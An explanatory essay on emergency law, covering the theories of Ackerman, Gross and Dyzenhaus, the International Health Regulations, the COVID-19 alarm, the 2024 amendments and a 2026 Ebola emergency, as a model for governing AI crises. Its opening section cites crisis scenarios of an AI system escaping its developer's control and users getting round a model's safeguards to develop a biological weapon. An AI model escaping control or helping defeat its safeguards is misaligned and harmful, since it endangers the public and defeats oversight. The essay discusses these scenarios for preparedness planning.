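# Pandemic emergency law as a model for AI crises, from the International Health Regulations to the COVID-19 inquiries

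## Emergency powers and how to judge them

Emergency powers let a government act faster, or restrict people more severely, than ordinary law permits. States have created them for wars, revolts, natural disasters and epidemics. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) found that 101 of the 180 states it studied declared a state of emergency between 1 January and 12 June 2020, nearly all of them from early March to early April.

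An emergency may require action within days or even hours, but a law that closes schools or confines people to their homes would normally go through public debate, amendment and a vote, and its legitimacy depends largely on those steps. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss, 2021), a study of American governors' powers in the pandemic, describes a tension between technocratic agility and democratic legitimacy in every emergency framework. Constitutional lawyers have mostly worried about governments taking too much power, but an emergency law can also fail when leaders do too little. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* points out that some leaders did almost nothing in 2020.

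Artificial intelligence now raises the same difficulty. An AI crisis is a fast-moving threat to public safety or security caused by the misuse or failure of an advanced AI system, or by the loss of human control over it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three cases for the US government: a system that speeds up AI research until it escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor that steals the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up the trained system), and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. The paper draws on pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity because experts in those fields plan for threats whose exact nature and timing they do not know. Pandemic law is also a useful model because most governments had to use it at the same time against the same threat, so researchers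 can compare the results.

### Four legal answers

According to *States of Emergencies*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's website, governments used three legal bases for their COVID-19 measures: a constitutional state of emergency, existing public health or disaster laws, and new emergency legislation. A fourth approach, older and less respectable than these, is for officials to act without legal authority and ask for approval afterwards.

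Pre-authorization gives an authority the power, before any crisis, to act quickly when stated conditions are met. Its main form is existing statutes, which the legislature can debate early and calmly. In the United States, a presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 opens special powers in more than 100 provisions of law, according to *Primer* (2020), a list of federal powers compiled at New York University. The weakness of such statutes is that legislators have to guess what the crisis will be, so they tend to draft broadly and give the power to one person. Weiss suggests that some of the American resistance to COVID-19 rules arose because state statutes gave governors virtually all the power to make them.

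A constitutional state of emergency goes further, because it can loosen the constitution's own limits for a time. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) compared several designs, which vary a good deal. Poland's president could declare an emergency for up to ninety days and extend it once, by sixty days, with the consent of the more powerful chamber of parliament. In South Africa, a simple majority of the National Assembly could approve an emergency of up to twenty-one days and then an extension of up to three months. Each later extension needed 60 percent of the Assembly.

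When neither a statute nor the constitution fits, a parliament can pass a new law quickly, but this leaves less time for scrutiny. Some countries amended their laws in 2020 after almost no review. Review lasted four days in the United Kingdom and twelve hours in Denmark, according to a contribution to Verfassungsblog's debate on COVID-19 and states of emergency. Norway's government drafted its coronavirus law in secret and had to rewrite it after lawyers and judges protested. Finland did better, as its standing parliamentary committees reviewed executive measures with help from outside constitutional experts.

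The last answer depends on after-the-fact ratification, in which a legislature approves emergency action already taken. At the start of the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, without first asking Congress. In Britain, the standard instrument for such cases is the Act of Indemnity, by which Parliament retroactively legalizes officials' unlawful acts.

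Governments mix these answers, and they usually make more law when they do. Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, observes that real emergencies seldom resemble the suspension of law that theorists imagine. Governments alter the normal rules without abandoning law.

### The basic terms

A trigger is the condition or formal finding that brings emergency powers into force. One example is the World Health Organization's declaration on 30 January 2020 that COVID-19 was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). At national level, a decree usually follows a trigger. A decree here means any binding rule that the executive makes under delegated or constitutional power, whatever its local name, including the rules that American governors issued on their own in 2020.

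A sunset clause makes a power or measure lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it, and it matters a great deal who can renew it. South Africa's 1963 detention law lapsed after twelve months unless the State President renewed it by proclamation, which left the decision with the government that was using the power.

Human rights law allows restrictions on many rights, including freedom of movement and assembly, even in ordinary times. Lundgren and colleagues list four conditions: the restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary in a democratic society, and be proportionate. A restriction is proportionate if its burden on the right does not outweigh the good it does. A ban on every outdoor gathering would probably fail this test if a limit on numbers protected people nearly as well.

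A state derogates when it formally and temporarily suspends some of its treaty obligations. Dyzenhaus's *The Constitution of Law* recounts how the United Kingdom derogated in advance from its commitments on detention when it amended its anti-terrorism law. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows derogation only in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that the state has officially proclaimed. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, must respect the state's other international obligations, and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. The Covenant rules out derogation from some rights, and a state that derogates from others must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, what it has suspended and why.

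Much of what governments did in 2020 did not need derogation, because the ordinary conditions for restricting rights already leave a lot of room in an epidemic. In April 2020, the human rights lawyer Martin Scheinin, quoted by Lundgren and colleagues, argued that the safe course was to rely on normal powers and insist on full compliance with rights.

### Ackerman, Gross and Dyzenhaus

The modern argument about emergency powers took shape after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its main examples concern terrorism and detention. It responds to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and a fascist, who held that law cannot govern an emergency because whoever decides that one exists also decides what to do about it. The law professors Bruce Ackerman, Oren Gross and David Dyzenhaus each tried to avoid that conclusion in a different way.

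Ackerman proposes a political check because he expects panic after an attack and does not trust judges to restrain it. His plan requires increasing legislative majorities to renew an emergency. The executive may act alone only until the legislature can meet, for one week if it is in session and at most two if it is not. A simple majority can then sustain the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal, from about the seventh or eighth month, 80 percent.

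Ackerman calls this the supermajoritarian escalator, and his case for it rests on incentives. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at the start, when their opposition would change nothing, and that vote makes it easier for them to oppose the emergency later. A government that will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use its powers mildly. Because it also has a reason to hide its mistakes, Ackerman would give opposition parties the majority on oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, an inquest with an opposition chair and majority would publish a report within a year.

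Ackerman offers some evidence that enough legislators would vote against renewing an emergency to block an 80 percent majority, which takes 88 of the 435 votes in the House. In the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that followed the 2001 attacks, 115 House members sided with a civil liberties group on at least 80 percent of the fifteen votes it scored. But a general record on civil liberties is a weak guide to how someone votes on renewing a particular emergency.

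In a pandemic, the larger worry is that the escalator could end emergency powers too soon. Ackerman designed it for rare, separate attacks and said it made most sense for those. A disease that returns in waves may be at its worst in the eighth month, when a little over a fifth of the legislature could end the measures against it. He would answer that a fixed limit is worse. Poland's rule ended the emergency regardless of conditions, and he thought such a gap between law and reality invited lawlessness.

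Gross, writing in 2003, feared that emergency measures stay in the law. If courts stretch the constitution to approve an extreme measure, the precedent survives the crisis. The standard example is *Korematsu* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Dyzenhaus describes Gross's alternative, the Extra-Legal Measures model, which leaves the law unchanged. Officials may break the law if they believe public safety demands it, provided they say openly what they are doing. The public then judges them, through the courts, the legislature or the executive, and either ratifies the action or leaves them to face the consequences. Officials should hesitate because they cannot know the verdict beforehand.

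The argument depends on officials being really uncertain whether they will be indemnified. Dyzenhaus doubts that this uncertainty would last, because once open law-breaking becomes a recommended practice, officials will rightly come to expect an Act of Indemnity. Ackerman objects instead that officials who have come to see law-breaking as a virtue may stir up the panic that excuses it.

Dyzenhaus wants governments to follow the rule of law in emergencies, which he distinguishes from rule by law. Rule by law requires only that a government have some legal authority for what it does, while the rule of law also requires it to respect principles such as giving detainees a fair chance to contest their detention. In a legal "black hole", the law places no constraints on the government. In a "grey hole", some procedures exist but are too weak to help anyone. He considers grey holes worse because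 they let the government appear to act lawfully while doing much as it likes.

Dyzenhaus's central example is apartheid South Africa. A 1963 law allowed the police to hold people for interrogation for up to ninety days, and under it they held Albie Sachs, later a judge of the country's Constitutional Court. The highest court at the time refused to order that Sachs be allowed books and writing materials, because the statute was plainly meant to put psychological pressure on detainees to talk. The detention had a statutory basis throughout, but in his judgment the ruling encouraged the security forces to think they could torture with impunity.

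Drawing on the Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, Dyzenhaus recommends legislation that lets judges supervise officials during the emergency itself. The obvious difficulty is the judges' record in such cases, which he himself calls "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". In 1942 Britain's highest court read a wartime rule that required "reasonable cause" for detention as if the minister's own belief were enough. Dyzenhaus replies that Ackerman's escalator has the same problem, because it also needs courts to enforce it against a government that ignores it.

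COVID-19 provided evidence that was not available to any of the three. Ginsburg and Versteeg's *The Bound Executive* (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries and found courts that insisted on correct procedure, weighed restrictions against rights, and in some cases ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures and local governments also pushed back. The survey covers only the first months of the pandemic, but Jeff King, drawing on more than fifty national studies, also concludes that extreme power grabs were largely kept in check. He favours purpose-built statutes that permit urgent action while courts and legislatures continue to operate.

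Ginsburg and Versteeg's result supports Dyzenhaus's position, with the large reservation that it may not hold in other kinds of crisis. They explain it by saying that a pandemic moves slowly, information about it is spread across the country, and the central government needs local governments to carry out the response. They argue that the executive is less bound in a security crisis. An AI crisis that unfolded in days, with the evidence inside one company and one intelligence agency, would be closer to a security crisis.

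### The five tests

These disputes, and the experience of 2020, suggest five questions to put to any emergency regime.

- Speed: how soon did action follow warning?
- Legality: was there a legal basis for the action when officials took it?
- Effect: did people or states comply, and did the measures help?
- Ending: did the powers end?
- Accountability: did anyone answer for their use?

The speed of a response should be measured from the warning. Italy declared its state of emergency on 31 January 2020, one day after the PHEIC was declared, while nearly all the other states that declared one waited until March or April. Legality should be judged by whether a measure had a legal basis when it was taken. Later ratification may excuse officials, but it does not supply a basis that was missing at the time. Dyzenhaus's grey holes are a reason to consider also whether the people affected could contest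 the measure.

The effect of an emergency rule is the hardest of the five criteria to assess. Compliance does not show that a rule helped, because people may obey a useless rule, or may already have been staying at home out of fear before the rule was made. Comparing countries is also difficult, because those that acted early differed from the rest in wealth, geography and much else.

An emergency can formally end while its measures pass into ordinary law, as Gross feared, so the test of ending has to cover both the emergency and its measures. Accountability may come through a court, an election or a public inquiry, which is an official investigation, independent of the ministers concerned, into what they did and why. It can also fall on the wrong people. After the pandemic, many American state legislatures stripped governors of emergency powers built up over generations, which Schwab (2026),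 in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls a shortsighted overcorrection. Whoever is governor in the next emergency will lack those powers, whether or not they had any part in the last one.

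## The International Health Regulations and the alarm over COVID-19

The main international rules on epidemics are the International Health Regulations (IHR), which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote in 2005. They require governments to report dangerous outbreaks, and they give one official, WHO's Director-General, the power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The declaration warns governments but does not itself close borders or schools. Each government decides how to use its own powers in response.

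The earlier version dated from 1951 and took its present name in 1969. By the time it was replaced, it covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members asked for a thorough revision in 1995, but the work went slowly until the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and 2003. SARS was a new disease, so the old rules did not require states to report it. They also made WHO depend on what governments chose to report officially. The 2005 text covers any event that may spread disease across borders, lets WHO use unofficial reports, and requires states to respect human rights when they apply it.

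WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) bind every member state that does not opt out, whereas most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. Each state had 18 months from formal notification to reject the regulations or enter a reservation. They took effect in 2007, 24 months after notification, for every state that had not rejected them, and by 2020 they had 196 parties. This method produces nearly universal law quickly, but it can also bind a country whose parliament has never debated the rules.

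### The procedure as it stood in 2020

The process starts with local health workers who see more illness or death than they would expect for the place and time, and who report it upwards. National authorities must be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours. To decide whether to tell WHO, they use a form in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
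- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. An urgent report should therefore reach WHO from a national ministry within three days. The threshold is low because notification does not commit anyone to declaring an emergency.

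A government may still prefer to keep quiet, because news of an outbreak can hurt its trade and tourism. Article 9 therefore lets WHO consider reports from other sources, such as the press or another state. Before acting on them, WHO must ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. If the government refuses WHO's offer to assess the risk together, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough to justify it. The Regulations otherwise protect governments that report. WHO generally cannot share what they disclose with other states until it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, with a few further exceptions.

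Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC, using a different test from the one for notification. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. If the Director-General thinks an event qualifies, he or she consults the state where it began. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the process continues anyway.

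The Director-General also takes advice from an Emergency Committee of experts, whom he or she selects for the event, mainly from a standing roster. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may put its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed. The committee advises on whether to declare an emergency and what to recommend. The Director-General then decides alone, and the affected state cannot veto a declaration.

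A declaration comes with temporary recommendations on matters such as the screening of travellers or the treatment of cargo. The Regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The declaration itself has no expiry date. The one for COVID-19 lasted until May 2023, and the one for polio, made in May 2014, was still in force ten years later. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* lists the main practical results of a declaration as information for all states, a committee to advise the Director-General, and the temporary recommendations. None of these gives a state a new duty to act against the disease.

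Article 43 also allows states to take stricter measures than WHO advises if the measures rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and if no reasonable alternative would achieve the same protection with less interference in travel or people's lives. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than a day, must generally inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. It must review the measure within three months. WHO may ask the state to reconsider, but cannot order it to.

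The duties to assess, notify, verify and give reasons are legally binding, unlike the advice on how to fight the disease. But the Regulations provide no sanction for breaching even these duties, so a government that hides an outbreak risks little under them beyond its reputation. States that disagree with each other are supposed to negotiate, and they go to arbitration only if they have accepted it. A dispute between WHO and a state goes to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states.

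### H1N1, Ebola and the reasons committees gave

WHO declared eight PHEICs between 2009 and 2024: H1N1 influenza in 2009, polio and West African Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019, COVID-19 in 2020, and mpox in 2022 and again in 2024. It declared another over Ebola in 2026. Critics attacked the H1N1 declaration as an overreaction and the 2014 Ebola declaration as much too late.

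The procedure worked quickly in 2009. The first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC the same day, 25 April. The committee's early advice was mild. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, it proposed that countries look more actively for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness.

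The dispute came later and concerned the separate scale of pandemic phases that WHO then used for influenza, on which it raised H1N1 to the highest phase. When the virus proved milder than many had feared, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. Villarreal, in *Pandemic*, a 2021 article on the legal meaning of the word, notes that the top pandemic phase drew intense scrutiny, including reports by an IHR Review Committee and the Council of Europe, while the PHEIC did not. The same charge against the PHEIC would be weak, because the Emergency Committee acknowledged in April 2009 that it lacked important information, and a declaration is supposed to respond to a risk before anyone knows how bad the outcome will be.

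In 2014 WHO made the opposite error. It reported Ebola in Guinea in March, and the virus spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, but the Director-General did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August. Villarreal attributes the delay to disagreement about what was happening in the three countries. The case also exposed a weakness in the procedure, which cannot formally begin until the Director-General decides to summon a committee. WHO's caution in 2014 may have been a reaction to the criticism of 2009, though the order of events alone cannot prove it.

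The next Ebola emergency showed that a committee can also delay a declaration. From 2018 the virus spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the Emergency Committee declined three times to recommend declaring a PHEIC. In April 2019 it acknowledged a high risk of regional spread but saw "no added benefit" in a declaration. At its third meeting it accepted that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread and still declined. It recommended a declaration a month later, after a first case in Goma, a Congolese transport hub of two million people, and because members wanted the world to pay more attention. The legal definition of a PHEIC includes neither the expected benefit of declaring one nor the need for publicity.

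A systematic study suggests that this was a general problem. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* covers 101 Emergency Committee statements from April 2009 to November 2023, issued by ten committees, seven of which dealt with events that WHO declared PHEICs. One researcher coded each statement by hand, without preset categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes.

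The committees had applied the criteria inconsistently. One reason for not declaring an emergency over Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) was that nobody had established human-to-human transmission. The first COVID-19 committee meeting did not lead to a declaration even though human-to-human transmission was known. The H1N1 committee did not call the outbreak "extraordinary" when it recommended declaring an emergency, but its reason for ending the emergency was that the outbreak was no longer extraordinary. Mullen and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion from 66 statements.

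The statements became fuller after COVID-19. Their average length rose from 1,020 words before the pandemic to 2,992 since, and the first mpox committee, in 2022, was the first to discuss all three parts of the definition explicitly. The committee advised against declaring an emergency, but the Director-General declared one after the second meeting, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee on the question. Clearer criteria had not brought the members to agreement, but outsiders could see what they disagreed about.

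The study relies on committees' published statements, and the reasons given there may not be the ones that persuaded the members. A second coder might also have sorted the statements differently. The published reasons still matter to governments, which have little other information for judging how serious an alarm is.

### From the first reports to the word "pandemic"

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, gives the most detailed official chronology of the alarm. WHO's members had called for an impartial review in May 2020. The Panel, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, drew on published studies, interviews and WHO's internal correspondence. The main dates are below, with some figures for late February and March from Villarreal.

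- **31 December 2019:** WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan by three routes. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask about media reports, a disease-tracking website posted a translated news story, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the city's health commission describing 27 cases.
- **1 to 5 January 2020:** WHO asked China for information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January. Chinese officials gave initial details of 44 cases that day. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.
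- **11 to 16 January:** The genetic sequence of the virus became public on 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China two days later, and Japan reported one on 16 January.
- **20 January:** Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was passing between people and that health workers had caught it.
- **22 and 23 January:** The Emergency Committee met and split over whether to recommend a PHEIC. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths.
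- **30 January:** The committee met again and recommended a declaration, which the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the same day. There were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.
- **4 February:** Tedros told member states of 20,471 confirmed cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries.
- **24 to 26 February:** WHO officials said that the organization no longer used the category "pandemic". Tedros then warned against using the word, while urging countries to prepare for a potential pandemic. There were 81,109 confirmed infections, and the virus had reached 37 countries outside China.
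- **11 March:** Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, with 118,319 confirmed infections and 4,292 deaths across 114 countries.

None of the three routes on 31 December involved a formal notification from China's government. The provision on unofficial reports thus worked as its drafters had intended after SARS, and WHO had warned every government within a week.

The warning was less satisfactory in describing the danger to governments. Before 20 January WHO said the virus might spread between people and recommended precautions for health workers, but it based its advice on the balance of existing evidence. The Independent Panel argues that WHO could also have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission until evidence showed otherwise. This seems right for a new respiratory disease, because the assumption would have done fairly little harm if it had been wrong, and the virus had already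 left China by the time the evidence was conclusive.

The committee's hesitation on 22 and 23 January is harder to defend under the text of the Regulations. The committee complained in its statement of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, since the Regulations then offered nothing between a full PHEIC and no PHEIC. When it recommended a declaration a week later, it pointed to the number of new cases in other countries. But the definition refers to the risk of international spread, and Villarreal notes that an outbreak can qualify even when it is not spreading across borders. In this case, Thailand and Japan had already reported infections. The Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

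On that view, the declaration came eight days late. Tedros did not use the word "pandemic" for another 41 days, and most governments took no concerted action until March.

### What the 2021 reviews concluded

Two reviews of the alarm appeared in the spring of 2021. The Independent Panel examined the whole international response, while a new IHR Review Committee, a group of experts that the Regulations provide for, examined how the rules had functioned. WHO's *Report of the Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health* (2021) went to the World Health Assembly on 30 April.

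The Panel criticized the Regulations as "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. It contrasted the near-instant exchange of data among scientists and disease-tracking sites with the slow verification, confidentiality and threshold requirements of the official process. Its summary calls the alert system ["too slow — and too meek"].

The Independent Panel also judged WHO itself under-powered for its task.

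The Review Committee placed more of the fault in how states and WHO had applied the Regulations than in the text itself. *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), a summary from the World Federation of Public Health Associations, contrasts the committee's findings with the complaint that the rules had constrained rapid action. The committee also reported that many states were confused about the difference between a PHEIC and a pandemic. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* adds that the committee suggested a new acronym and a clearer explanation of what a declaration means. According to Villarreal, the committee advised against creating several levels of emergency, but the member states later added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", in their 2024 amendments.

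The Panel criticized governments just as severely, calling February 2020 "a lost month". It explains that most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and that waiting seemed less disruptive than acting while the severity of the disease remained uncertain. A louder alarm might have helped with the first problem, but it would have done less about the second, because acting early causes immediate disruption and a government may never be able to show that it prevented anything.

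The Panel's evidence that speed mattered comes from 28 countries, which it chose to include the best, worst and median death rates. Countries that recognized the threat early and responded comprehensively did much better than those that waited. But several of the countries that acted early were Asian countries that had built new agencies and command structures after SARS, which may explain part of the difference.

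### Travel bans

Many governments imposed travel restrictions, although WHO had advised against them on 30 January, based on the information then available. The Review Committee saw a "tension" between such advice and Article 43, which allows stricter national measures. Devex reports that most states that explained their restrictions cited the novelty of the virus, the lack of knowledge about it, and worries about their limited capacity to respond.

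A travel ban imposed against WHO's advice did not automatically break the Regulations. It broke them if a less restrictive measure would have given the same protection, and in early February nobody could say with much confidence whether one would. A country with few tests and few hospital beds had a better case for closing its border than one that could trace and isolate every arrival.

It makes sense for the rules to discourage travel bans, because a government that expects other countries to cut it off has less reason to report its next outbreak promptly. But the Panel found that the Regulations put more emphasis on what states should not do than on what they should. That was a poor balance in February 2020, because a government could fully follow WHO's advice on borders and still do almost nothing at home.

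### Did states ignore an adequate alarm?

WHO's defenders can say that the alarm was good enough and governments failed to heed it. On 30 January the Emergency Committee said that it was still possible to interrupt the spread if countries took strong measures to detect cases early, isolate and treat them, trace contacts and promote social distancing. The more successful countries went on to do roughly that. A few governments had started before they had a confirmed case, with much the same public information as everyone else.

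The reply is largely right about the weeks after 30 January. Most of the governments that waited through February would probably also have waited through an extra week of warning in January. Some might have acted sooner, and early days are especially valuable when infections are growing exponentially, so the committee's delay was not harmless, but it was a smaller failure than the governments' own delay.

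Even so, the alarm was easy to misread. WHO had used the same label for Zika and polio, neither of which had led most countries to change daily life. Jee (2020), one of the emergency committee's 15 members, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak public health systems and help WHO support them. A health minister in a rich country could have concluded that the warning was meant mainly for other countries. In late February, WHO's reluctance to use the word "pandemic" may have added to the impression that countries could avoid the worst without much disruption.

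The word "pandemic" seems to have had more influence than the formal declaration. As Villarreal points out, the statement of 11 March had no discernible legal consequences, and no binding instrument defined a pandemic at the time, yet many governments cited the statement in their own emergency declarations. This does not prove that the word made them act. They had stronger reasons by then, because the number of affected countries had tripled in the previous two weeks and some hospitals were filling up.

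### The missing link to national law

Another possible reason for the weak response is that national law often did not mention a PHEIC. A review in the *Lancet*, *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), searched national legislation for references to a PHEIC or a pandemic. Only 16 percent of the countries referred to a PHEIC, while 37.5 percent referred to a pandemic. (The abstract gives the number of countries as 28 in one place, but 37.5 percent of 28 is not a whole number, and 37.5 percent of 48 is 18.) Most of these countries therefore had no named trigger in domestic law for the most serious declaration the Director-General could make.

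The figures do not show that governments lacked the power to act. A public health statute can let a minister respond to any serious infectious disease without mentioning WHO, and a law that mentions a PHEIC may give it little legal effect. Before the pandemic, about two-thirds of countries reported to WHO, in self-assessments, that they had full enabling legislation and financing for health emergencies. The review acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether a reference to WHO's declaration in national law would speed up a country's response.

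A fully automatic trigger would let an international official switch on emergency powers in countries that a disease might never reach, as with Zika in much of the world. It could also delay the alarm, because committee members would have more reason to hesitate if their advice would activate restrictions in dozens of countries. A lighter obligation would avoid most of these problems. A national law could require the government to publish its own risk assessment within a few days of a PHEIC and to explain to parliament why it was or was not using its powers. Under such a law, ministers could still have chosen to wait in February 2020, but they would have had to defend that choice while there was time to change it.

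## The amended Regulations and the 2026 Ebola emergency

WHO's member states adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. They had argued over equitable access to medicines, technology transfer, finance and compliance checks, and they adopted much less than was originally proposed. The main addition was a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency.

The new level is above the PHEIC, so it does not address the Emergency Committee's complaint in January 2020 that declaring a PHEIC was a yes-or-no decision. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" below the PHEIC but dropped it.

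### What changed and what did not

A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that involves a communicable disease and also meets four conditions, which appear in the text that the Council of the EU reproduces:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It has exceeded the capacity of those states' health systems to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
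- It has caused substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

All four conditions must hold at once. For the first three, a high risk that they will be met is enough, so the Director-General need not wait until hospitals are full in several countries. But an epidemic does not qualify, however many people it kills, if it is concentrated in one country and threatens few others.

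The higher label adds little legal force, because the procedure is the same and the recommendations that follow are still non-binding.

The amended Regulations now require WHO to help states get fair access to vaccines, tests and other health products in an emergency, and to work to remove obstacles to that access. Governments undertake to support this effort only as far as their own law and available resources allow, so a government that kept scarce vaccines for its own population could probably still claim to comply. A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism looks for funding gaps and tries to raise money to fill them, but it has no guaranteed income. A new, purely consultative committee of all the states parties discusses how well they are implementing the rules. WHO still cannot order a government to do anything, and a state that breaks the rules still faces no sanction.

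### The states that refused

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, a year after WHO notified governments of them. According to the South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries, they bound every state that had not rejected them or entered a reservation before 19 July. Eleven of the 196 parties rejected them, the Ugandan newspaper New Vision reports. Earlier versions of the Regulations continue to apply to those eleven, which may withdraw their rejections at any time.

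The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The State Department and the health department complained that the amendments expanded WHO's role and had lacked adequate public input, in a statement republished in part by Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan (2025). 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* says the United States objected on grounds of sovereignty over national health policy. Italy also refused the amendments.

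The sovereignty objection is weak as a reading of the text, because WHO gained no power to direct any country's health policy. It makes more sense as a worry about pressure, since a government that did little during a declared pandemic emergency would have to explain why, and some national laws may come to attach consequences to the new label. The complaint about public input is fairer, because the rules bind states unless they opt out.

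The United States then left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It gave up its vote on future amendments, and WHO lost its largest government donor. It is debatable whether a state that leaves WHO remains a party to the Regulations, which were made for members but allow non-members to join. A few months later, the United States was the largest funder of an international emergency response coordinated by WHO, even though it was no longer a member.

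### The declaration of 17 May 2026

On 14 May 2026 the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 blood samples from Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no approved vaccine or treatment. The Congolese government declared an outbreak on 15 May, and Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. In 2014 the PHEIC declaration for Ebola came more than four months after the first report.

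WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri as of 16 May, along with two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, that had no apparent link to each other. WHO reasoned that so many positive samples, two separate exported cases and clusters of deaths across Ituri suggested an outbreak much larger than the one detected. It treated this uncertainty as a reason to declare an emergency, whereas in January 2020 uncertainty had helped to delay the declaration. Modellers at Imperial College London later estimated that 400 to 800 people in the DRC might already have had the disease by the day of the 2026 declaration.

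In remarks published on 20 May, Tedros noted that he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and relied on paragraph 2 of Article 12, which says that if the affected state agrees there is an emergency, the Director-General must ask the committee for its views on the recommendations. The legal position is less clear because another paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider when deciding whether an emergency exists. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so there was little reason to dispute the procedure.

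Skipping the committee therefore saved two days. It could save much more time in a case like the Congolese Ebola epidemic of 2018 and 2019. Tedros did not need the amendments to do this, because the paragraph he used was already in the 2005 text. He could have tried the same thing in January 2020 if China had agreed.

He also found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The committee agreed. It rated the global risk as low and the national and regional risk as high, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*. Ebola spreads through direct contact with bodily fluids, so it was unlikely to spread widely in several countries. That judgement was still reasonable in November, by which time France, Kenya and Nigeria had also confirmed cases but none had sustained transmission.

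### Three rounds of advice

The first temporary recommendations came on 22 May. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised the DRC and Uganda to declare a health emergency under their own laws, monitor every contact of a patient for 21 days, and screen people leaving the country. It also advised them to give food and money to people under movement restrictions and to pay health workers on time. Neighbouring countries were to treat even a suspected case as an emergency and investigate it within 24 hours. Every state was to report quarterly on what it had done, which gives WHO a record of compliance, although WHO cannot compel states to comply.

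The advice to declare a national emergency partly addresses the weak link between WHO's emergency declarations and domestic law. Each government still chooses which legal power to use, but under the advice a single suspected case should start the process in any of Uganda's neighbours.

The committee met again on 18 August. New recommendations followed on 24 August, just as the first set reached its three-month limit, and included a section on social measures, mass gatherings and domestic travel. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee expressed "grave concern" about the epidemic's growth in the DRC and praised Uganda, which had brought the disease under control. By 26 August there were 5,815 confirmed cases, nearly all in the DRC.

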